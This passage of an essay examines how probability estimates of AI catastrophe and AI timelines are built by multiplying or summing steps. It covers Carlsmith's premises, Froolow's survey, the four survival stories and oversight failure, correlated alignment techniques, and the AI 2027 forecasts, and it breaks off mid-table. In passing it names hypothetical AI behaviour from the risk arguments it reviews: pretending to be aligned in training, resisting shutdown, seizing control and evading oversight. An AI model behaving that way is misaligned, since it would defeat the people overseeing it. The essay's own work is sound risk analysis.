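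Carlsmith shares part of this complaint. He lists a possible bias in which people fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. But he points out that using only a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Someone asked only "will AI end in catastrophe?" may not notice that the answer depends on incentives, technical difficulty and people failing to respond.

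That reply seems right, but it leaves open which error is larger. Carlsmith checked by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. (The shorter version should not come out lower than the longer one, because its three claims hold whenever all six do, but its exact product is 4.6%.) The agreement is weak evidence, because he had set out to make his probabilities consistent and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias after he had spent so long thinking in terms of six premises.

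### Drawing each step from a different person

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an attempt to take uncertainty more seriously, gives a much lower estimate. A health economist who writes as Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The foundation put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

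Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The six questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed the invention of AGI and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product is 18.7%.

Froolow objected that multiplying averages ignores how widely people disagree. The essay instead uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplies the six answers. Froolow did this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the products was 1.6%.

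The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converted the result back to a probability. This average gives very low values a lot of influence. The simple mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 9%.

Froolow is right that low draws and high draws don't cancel, because after one step at 10%, even a step at 100% can't bring the product back up. This explains why so many of the products are tiny, but it doesn't lower the overall probability. When the draws are independent, the simple mean of the products equals the product of the simple means, however much people disagree. In Froolow's figures, the six simple means multiply to 9.7%, and the simulated products have a simple mean of 9.6%. The gap between 9.6% and 1.6% comes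 entirely from the choice of average.

The simple mean is the right choice for the question the essay asks. Froolow treats each product as a world we might be living in, and in about 5% of those worlds the risk is 50% or more. Those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

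The random draws are also flawed because they combine different people's answers, such as one person's view of the third step with another's view of the fourth. This affects the simple mean too. When Froolow later multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, both averages rose.

| Source of the probabilities | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
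| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| A single question about the overall risk | not given | 23.2% |

### Why the simple mean nearly doubles

Let p be a respondent's answer for one step and q the same person's answer for the next, and write E for the average over respondents. The covariance of p and q is the average of (p − E[p]) × (q − E[q]). It is positive when people who give a high p also tend to give a high q. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives

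E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p,q)

Independent draws set the covariance to zero and leave only the product of the averages. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Both steps average 50%, so independent draws give 25% on average. But the respondents' own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The 16-point difference is the covariance. Deng's equation for identical pumps is the special case where p and q are the same number. With six steps, the formula applies again each time another step is multiplied in.

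Correlation has little or no effect on the geometric mean. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are correlated. In the two-person example, the geometric mean of the products is 9% either way. Froolow uses the geometric mean of odds, which rises slightly, from 1.6% to 2.3%. That change alone makes the effect of correlation look minor, but the simple mean rose by 80%.

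Froolow defended the random draws with a table of the correlations between answers to different questions. It showed more positive correlations than chance would produce, but most involved a single step, the difficulty of aligning AI, or making it pursue the goals people intend. A model with only four steps gave much the same result. Froolow concluded that independence was a reasonable approximation that might lower the answer by about half, which is tolerable when the answer is already uncertain by a factor of ten.

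But small correlations can still matter when there are many of them, and six questions make 15 pairs. Suppose half the respondents average 83% per step and the other half 53%, and that within each half the answers are unrelated. Drawing each step's answer at random from all respondents would then give about 10%, while multiplying each respondent's own answers and averaging the results would give about 17%. These nearly match Froolow's two figures, and a difference of that size between worried and unworried people would not be surprising.

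Froolow was asked about a more extreme case, in which one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, so their totals are one in a million and 94%. The simple mean is 47%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.4%. Froolow still preferred 0.4%, because taking the simple mean treats the first person's view as if it were roughly 1%. The 0.4% figure may fairly describe where the two people stand, but it is wrong as a probability, because someone who thinks each of them equally likely to be right should put the chance of catastrophe at nearly half.

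The survey also offers a rare test of Yudkowsky's claim that splitting drives estimates down. Froolow thought the respondents were consistent, because multiplying the group's average for each step gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% they gave when asked directly for the overall risk. But the product of the averages need not match any respondent's own product. When each person's step probabilities are multiplied first and the products are averaged in the same way, the result is 2.3%, a tenth of the direct estimate. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%, and one gave four such answers. Some of the gap may reflect routes to catastrophe outside the six steps, but it's hard to believe that people who meant their step probabilities would have given such a high overall risk when asked directly.

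### Correlated opinions and connected events

Froolow's defence covered two issues. The first is whether the events are connected. If AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, people will be keener to use it, will trust it with more, and will find it harder to stop. Froolow also gives an example of a link that lowers the risk: if the first AGI is a simulated human brain, an easy solution to alignment may arrive with it. Conditional probabilities account for such links, because a respondent answering the fifth question is supposed to imagine a world where the first four steps have already happened.

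The other issue is whether opinions are correlated, so that a person who gives a high answer to one question tends to give high answers to the rest. This can happen even if the steps don't influence one another, because each respondent's view of how AI will develop affects all of their answers. Conditional questions leave this correlation in the answers, but the random draws discard it. The draws also separate answers from the conditions they assumed, since a respondent's answer to the fifth question depends on how that person imagined the first four.

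Some of the correlation may come from temperament, but mixing up the answers would not improve the forecast even then. If gloomy people are wrong about one step because they are gloomy, they are probably wrong about the others for the same reason. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the gloomy or the cheerful people are right still has one uncertainty that affects all six steps.

One person's opinions can also be correlated with each other. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also has two doubts about the whole argument. The story seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and such predictions usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with were also already worried about it. Both doubts suggest that his estimate might be too high, and he tried to allow for them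 only "hazily". Shared error in a list of steps therefore doesn't always mean that the danger is greater than the product of their probabilities.

### Letting events happen in another order

Froolow also used the survey in a second essay, on structural uncertainty. Carlsmith's premises form a single sequence that either reaches catastrophe or stops. Froolow turned this into a race between an AI catastrophe, a lasting solution to the alignment problem, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, where the first to occur determines the outcome. To ensure that any change in the result came from the structure, Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew only the dates at random from the survey.

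The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The typical respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only these typical dates, the solution would always arrive slightly too late. With a spread of dates, the solution sometimes arrives first. In the same model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

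This result is a useful corrective because better modelling lowered the estimate, but the size of the cut is doubtful. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly may expect safety research to do the same. The two dates would then tend to move together, and the solution would come first less often than separate draws suggest. Only about 20% of respondents themselves put the solution strictly before the catastrophe. Respondents who expected a timely solution may also have lowered their step probabilities to reflect it, in which case comparing the dates counts that solution twice. Part of the third had also moved to other disasters, so it did not make the overall outcome safer.

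### A one-in-250 chance by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by that year. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less, so expensive superhuman systems wouldn't count. They listed ten steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

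| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for each human's worth of work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
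| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that getting above 10% would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Ten steps do need to average about 79% each to reach 10%. But Yudkowsky argues that the right conditional probabilities often feel unreasonably high until the earlier steps have happened.

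Critics of the estimate answer that success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely. Suppose the first two steps have happened, and companies have AI that can learn any job faster than a person. That AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so investors would spend heavily on chips and power plants. The AI could also help design the chips and robots and make itself cheaper to run. The figures of 16% for low cost and 46% for expanded production then look too low, even if they are sensible guesses for conditions in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did label their figures as conditional, so the dispute is over whether they raised them enough to account for the earlier steps.

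The first five steps multiply to about 1%, and the five ways progress could be derailed reduce that by a factor of less than three, so the first five steps account for most of the low estimate. If the critics are right that each of the four steps after the algorithms has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total rises from 0.4% to 9%. That 80% may be too high, because factories and power stations take years to build however clever the designer, and a late breakthrough in algorithms would leave little time for the other steps before 2043. Even so, these objections don't justify an estimate as low as 0.4%.

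### Which estimates survive

One way to test a multiplied estimate is to allow for the chance that the forecaster's overall view is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every step is much more likely than the forecaster thinks, at 90% each, and that otherwise the stated figures are right. Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's rises from 0.4% to nearly 4%, almost ten times as high. A small doubt that affects every step can raise an estimate proportionally more when the estimate is lower. If instead there is a 10% chance that one of the steps is impossible, both estimates fall by only a tenth.

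Good conditional probabilities already account for this doubt, so someone who finds the alternative plausible but still gets the lower number hasn't updated enough on the earlier steps.

Carlsmith's estimate is still reasonable as a rough one. His premises are conditional, he explained how the earlier ones affected the later ones, and he published a range of 1% to 40%. As an estimate of the total risk from all routes, 5% is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves some routes out, and people who imagine that the earlier steps have happened rarely raise their estimates for the later steps enough. Nate Soares, and Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, think the framing also biases the estimate downwards, because in their view survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. Carlsmith's own doubts about his social circle are a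 reason for a lower estimate, but the arithmetic can't settle how much weight they deserve.

Froolow's 1.6% is not a sound estimate of the risk, because it depends on drawing each step's probability separately and on an average that isn't a probability of catastrophe. The 17.3% fairly summarizes what the respondents' own estimates for the steps imply, though the respondents were 42 volunteers from websites concerned with AI risk and may all be wrong in the same direction.

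The case for under 1% by 2043 is the weakest of the three as a statement of confidence, even if transformative AGI on that demanding definition turns out to be unlikely. To keep the total below 1%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have to give less than about a 1.7% chance to the scenario in which each of their ten steps is 90% likely, which is a lot of certainty about twenty years of a fast-moving technology.

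## Can a list of safeguards, or of routes to disaster, justify near-certainty?

Multiplying moderate probabilities can produce an extreme one. If disaster happens only when four safeguards all fail, and each safeguard works nine times out of ten, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. If survival depends on clearing five hurdles, and people have a 40% chance of clearing each, the chance of disaster is 99%. Both calculations assume the items are independent, so a single cause that affects all of them would make the first figure too low and the second too high.

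### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith asked what has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked in *AI Survival Stories* how humanity might survive. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that such systems will destroy humanity. In each of their four survival stories, one premise is false.

| Survival story | What happens | Main challenge |
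|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Capabilities keep rising, and money and talent keep arriving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that no single one can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy people | Competition for resources and for control sets their goals against ours |
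| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fallible people and devices would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years |

Humanity survives if any one of these comes true. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy, at any time in the next few thousand years. Its probability is

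P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau or ban) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three failed)

If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each safeguard 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges in the table rule out the strong optimist's view, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. (They also write that the optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio for destruction. For survival it is about three.)

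This formula is the chain rule, so it doesn't need the safeguards to be independent. But Cappelen and colleagues also claim that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others, and anyone who believes that will judge each safeguard without conditioning on the others. The claim looks too strong, since they later say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people would be hard both to align and to control.

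A single cause could weaken all four safeguards. If AI improves much faster than people expect, there is no technical plateau, and there is little time to negotiate a ban, test alignment methods or build oversight. Suppose the strong optimist gives this scenario a 10% chance, and thinks each safeguard would have a 30% chance of working in it and about a 97% chance otherwise. Each safeguard is still 90% reliable overall. But even if the safeguards are independent within each scenario, the chance that all four fail is now 2.4%, about 240 times the optimist's original figure.

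The failure of one safeguard can also make another more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI that the safety system can't stop destroys humanity. If the safety system had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. To the extent that safeguards are linked in this way, assuming they are independent overstates the risk.

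### When one safeguard rests on another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects to the 50% for oversight. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably use AI to monitor AI, and that works only if the monitors are aligned. So once alignment has failed, this kind of oversight has failed too. Grossi splits oversight into a kind that relies on AI and a kind that doesn't, and treats the two as equally likely. Only half of the 50% is then left for oversight after alignment fails, and the chance of destruction is

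0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but 9.4% is 50% more than 6.25%. (The increase is a third of the new figure, which may be where the 33% comes from.)

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only one of the three kinds remains. Oversight then has a 17% chance of working, and the chance of destruction is 10.4%. This step is less convincing, because Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as detecting and disabling powerful systems, whereas a ban would prevent them from existing.

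The result also depends on how one sorts the cases. In the table below, every kind of oversight is assumed to be equally likely, and only the number of kinds someone chooses to distinguish changes.

| Kinds of oversight | Kinds that can still work | Chance that oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 17% | 10.4% |
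| 10 | 1 | 5% | 11.9% |

The figure can't go above 12.5%, the risk with no oversight at all, but Grossi's own assumptions could take it that far. Grossi assumes that aligned AI guarantees successful oversight. If AI becomes powerful, and alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance overall, the cases with aligned AI account for all of oversight's 50%, so oversight never succeeds when alignment fails.

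The best defence of the 6.25% is that Cappelen and colleagues meant their 50% to be conditional on alignment having failed, so a careful reader would already have excluded oversight that depends on alignment. Alignment may also be a matter of degree. In a reply to other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention research on using a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one, which could work even if the stronger one is misaligned. Grossi is still right that 50% is a generous default for oversight once alignment has failed.

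Grossi also points out that trying one safeguard can damage the next. If governments attempt a ban and funding dries up, but someone builds powerful AI anyway, the methods for overseeing it may be out of date. On the other hand, nobody can say how many survival stories are missing from the list. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%, and if that story is really four separate ones with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a single number.

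### Techniques with the same weak points

The four survival stories are at least very different from one another. AI companies' safeguards are more alike, and the companies increasingly rely on stacking several of them, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the risk for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

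Even an unlikely shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. If some condition has a 1% chance of arising and would defeat all ten techniques, the total risk is at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Reactor engineers include such common causes in their models.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions might cause each one to fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, AI that pretends to be aligned during training, and AI that behaves well in training but differently elsewhere. Three techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current training share almost all their weak points. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on a second AI's ratings, and the third on supervision from a weaker model. All three fine-tune a model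 after its main training and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

Other techniques complement each other better. Dung and Mai think AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, could expose an AI that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that represent concepts such as honesty, could be fooled by such an AI but avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques, including these two, could still fail if an AI generalises badly from its training.

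Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a misaligned system can do. They judged whether a condition could plausibly defeat a technique, but didn't estimate how likely that was. So their work shows that the one-in-10-billion figure is unreachable with current methods, but it doesn't provide another figure.

### Must many things go right?

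Nate Soares and Eli Lifland think survival needs many things to go right, and they object that Carlsmith's model counts the world as safe if any one of its premises fails. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses "conjunctive" for models like Carlsmith's, in which disaster requires every premise to hold, and "disjunctive" for models like Soares's, in which any one of several failures is enough for disaster. It calls both simplifications.

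Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that an AI indifferent to people could choose among many destructive plans and would need only one to work. A good outcome is much more delicate, because someone has to use a powerful AI to prevent every other AI from destroying the world and then hand control to a process that will use the future well. Soares also thinks that building an AI that reliably defers to people would take a mastery of its inner workings that nobody is close to having.

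Lifland suggests thinking about AI like a board game and asking which positions would make winning likely. One might be a world where the leading developers have agreed to slow down and trustworthy AI monitors for dangerous systems. Lifland worries that readers of Carlsmith's premises picture one AI and ask whether it will take over. The harder question is whether the world can reach a point where no developer anywhere releases an AI that takes over.

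Having many developers raises the risk of disaster, but how much depends on why they would fail. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. Now suppose they all use the same safety method, which has a 90% chance of being sound, and that if it is flawed, each developer independently has a 50% chance of disaster. Each developer's risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. More developers therefore add much more risk if the danger is individual carelessness than if it is a flaw in a shared method.

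Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody releases such systems. He thought a broader focus on winning would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

Listing hurdles to survival also invites the mistake that Yudkowsky accuses sceptics of making when they list the steps to catastrophe. The five hurdles with a 40% chance each gave a 1% chance of survival. Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be one where people clear each hurdle 70% of the time or one where they clear it 10% of the time. The average chance per hurdle is still 40%, but the chance of clearing all five is 8%. A world where people manage to align the first powerful AI probably has careful developers and manageable science, so people there are also more likely to use that AI well.

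The same caution applies to risks that add up over many years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight will probably fail eventually because small risks accumulate over thousands of years. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 years is 95%. But if oversight is equally likely to be sound, with no yearly risk, or flawed, with a yearly risk of 0.2%, the average yearly risk is the same and the chance of disaster over the whole period falls to about 50%. Cappelen and colleagues do say that the risks add up only if they are not perfectly correlated, and they expect new capabilities to keep creating new dangers, which would make the years more nearly independent.

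### One reason or several?

Soares's own estimates are close to certainty. He gave an 85% chance that people can build dangerous AI by 2070, a 95% chance that aligning it will be much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and a 95% chance that the misaligned systems will then disempower humanity. Multiplying these gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, or 90% if people can build such AI by 2070. He suspected that both figures were too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy himself. He would have been more hopeful if the AI arrived after 2070.

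Soares's 90% is the product of two conditional probabilities, not a sum over separate routes. But both probabilities depend heavily on one picture, in which an AI that thinks well enough can gain overwhelming power quite suddenly. Carlsmith questioned that picture, noting that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. He asked how optimistic Soares would be if AI progressed more slowly or overwhelming power were harder to get, and he expected this to be an important source of their disagreement.

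Lifland agrees with Soares that survival needs many things to go right, but his own six probabilities multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of catastrophe by any AI-related path at 35–40%. So that belief doesn't by itself lead to near-certainty of catastrophe.

Arguments for a very high risk often list many reasons why alignment is hard. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect several from Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and others. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. People can't state their values exactly, so they will train AI on an imperfect substitute. Training may produce goals that nobody intended. Once an AI has taken control, people can't try again.

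These five reasons all support one claim, that alignment will fail, and counting them as separate evidence can make the case look much stronger than it is. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each reason doubles the odds of failure. If the five reasons are independent, the odds reach 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five restate one underlying reason, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The right figure is probably in between. Choosing the wrong goal and failing to train in the right one are different mistakes, and a developer who avoided one could still make the other. But a method that showed which goals a system had learned would help with several of the five problems at once.

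Some routes to catastrophe are more clearly separate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. A catastrophe through misuse could begin with an AI that works exactly as its developers intended, so solving alignment would not prevent it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* also argues for including several kinds of catastrophe, because wider coverage should give more confidence in the estimate. Wider coverage does prevent omissions, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure can fail together, and that analysts must look for such shared weaknesses before making claims about overall risk. All four routes also require AI to be powerful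 enough, so a technical plateau would prevent them all.

People who are nearly certain of catastrophe can reply that they don't need to identify separate routes to it. We can be almost certain that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without listing the ways it could happen. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a general argument of this kind, which it calls the Human Fragility Argument. Humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so a powerful system that reshapes the world without regard for human needs will probably make it unliveable.

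This reply is logically sound. One strong argument can justify high confidence without any assumption about independence, including for an optimist who has a very good argument for expecting a technical plateau. But the forecast can't be much more certain than the argument behind it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 100% if the argument is right and 30% if it is wrong. To put the total risk above 99%, someone would have to be more than 98.5% sure that the argument is right.

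People disagree about whether any existing argument justifies that much confidence. Growiec and Prettner say there is only one way to get an AI's goals right and many ways to get them wrong, but this counts the possibilities without considering how likely each one is. There are also far more ways to build an aeroplane that crashes than one that flies, but engineers don't choose designs at random. A pessimist will answer that engineers learned from crashes, while AI developers must succeed on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it. If developers can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, alignment is closer to ordinary engineering and 99% is too high.

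Even a misaligned AI might not destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues sympathised with a critic who observed that countries have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy each other. They answered that deterrence works only between sides of roughly comparable power, so it would not protect people from a vastly more powerful AI.

### Working from both ends

*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) proposes combining the two kinds of list. Both will probably be incomplete. Missing ways to survive makes the risk estimate too high, so that estimate serves as an upper bound. Missing ways to be destroyed makes the estimate too low, so it serves as a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Dung's example of an overlooked way to survive is a world with many powerful AIs, several of them misaligned, that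 hold one another in check.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound, and offered to add Dung's example as a fifth story. They doubted that the overestimate was large, since someone who lists the common reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will usually have covered the real one. That seems fair for parties, because people have plenty of experience with them, but nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

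Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from the four survival stories should not be read as a floor and a ceiling, because the 6.25% is an illustration and the two figures cover different periods and define catastrophe differently. Dung's bounds deal only with stories missing from a list. They hold only if the probabilities on the list are right, and an analyst who overlooks a shared cause of failure gets those wrong too. Allowing a one-in-ten chance that all four safeguards are weak raised the strong optimist's "upper bound" from 0.01% to 2.4%.

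## Are AI timeline models too sure of their dates?

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Most of these models start from today's date and add the time each remaining stage will take. Errors shared across the stages don't cancel out in the sum, so a forecaster who treats the stages as unrelated will get too narrow a range of dates.

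Modellers get their range of dates from a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws values for inputs such as how fast AI is improving and how good it needs to get, then calculates the date they imply. The median forecast is the middle date. The 80% interval spans the middle 80% of the dates, so it reflects only what the modeller allowed to vary.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose AI has four stages to get through, and each should take five years, with a standard deviation of two. The best guess for the total is 20 years. Each stage has a variance of 4, and there are 12 pairings between stages, so with a correlation of r the variance of the total is

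4 × 4 + 12 × 4r = 16 + 48r

The table assumes that the total follows a bell curve.

| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval | Chance it takes under 10 years | Chance it takes over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 13 to 27 years | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 years | 10 to 30 years | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 8 years | 7 to 33 years | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The best guess is 20 years in every row. But a forecaster who assumes independence will treat the chance of AI within ten years as negligible, whereas with a correlation of 0.5 it is about one in 18. The same is true of the chance that AI takes more than 30 years.

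The time a stage takes usually has a lopsided distribution, because it can't be less than zero but can run to decades. In that case, correlation between stages moves the median as well as widening the range. Suppose each of four stages is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. If they are independent, the median total is 16 months. If all four always take the same time, the total is 4, 12 or 36 months, and the median is 12. The average is 17.3 months either way. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the median date too late, unlike in the election forecasts, where shared polling error widened the range without moving its centre.

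### How the AI 2027 forecast drew its inputs

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and soon becoming far more capable than people. Its supplement on dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, at 30 times the speed, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Lifland is the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own estimates.

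The time-horizon method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In early 2025 the horizon at an 80% success rate was 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They then guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months of work, while Lifland guessed 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Two smaller inputs allow for making the AI fast and cheap, and for companies having better models in-house than they have released.

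Getting from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings, so this forecast is a sum of 16 stages. Each run uses a single doubling time throughout, which treats the doublings as perfectly correlated. At a steady pace, the interval for the doubling time gives a range of 3.4 to 12 years. Drawing a new doubling time for each doubling would have narrowed the range to about 6 to 8.5 years. Extending a trend therefore automatically allows for a lot of shared error, and may allow for too much, because trends do change along the way.

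Lifland and Jurkovic don't state a correlation between the doubling time, the required horizon and the other inputs to this method, and it isn't obvious whether one should be positive or negative. If AI progress is slow in general, making the AI cheap will probably also take longer, and the dates should spread further apart. But if companies train their models on tasks like METR's, the horizon could double quickly while becoming a weaker measure of ability. A short doubling time would then go with a long required horizon, and the errors would partly cancel.

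The gaps method first estimates when AI will do about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland's 80% interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The method then adds the time needed to cross each gap between the test and the real job, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
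| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The forecasters calculated the size of the gap for longer tasks from the time-horizon inputs and judged the other six gaps more directly. For each of those six, FutureSearch's forecasters gave a longer estimate than Lifland, and Jurkovic never gave a longer one than Lifland. The six medians add up to 62 months for FutureSearch, 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. People who think one obstacle is hard tend to think they all are, and Froolow's random draws discarded this kind of pattern.

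Lifland and Jurkovic drew the sizes of the six gaps with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that the difficulties of acquiring the different skills are probably related. The correlation has the largest effect at the extremes. If the gaps were independent, all six would land in the shortest tenth of their ranges about once in a million runs. At a correlation of 0.7, this happens about once in 70 runs, and all six land in the longest tenth equally often.

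The forecasters mention this correlation only for the gaps. If AI mastered RE-Bench late, that would suggest slow progress, which would lengthen the gaps too, so the forecast is probably still somewhat too narrow. But the published ranges are generally wide enough to show that the forecasters were uncertain.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Gaps method | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
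| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The figures are medians with 80% intervals. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on the scenario, complain that newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction. In their models, 2027 was close to the most likely year, but most of the probability fell on other years.

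### The curve behind the dates

A computational physicist who worked through the published code argued that the model's form was highly questionable, apart from the numbers in it. The clearest example is how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The table shows when AI reaches the required horizon in each case, with the other inputs at their medians and no adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up research.

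| Each doubling takes | Lifland's required horizon (10 years) | Jurkovic's required horizon (1.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
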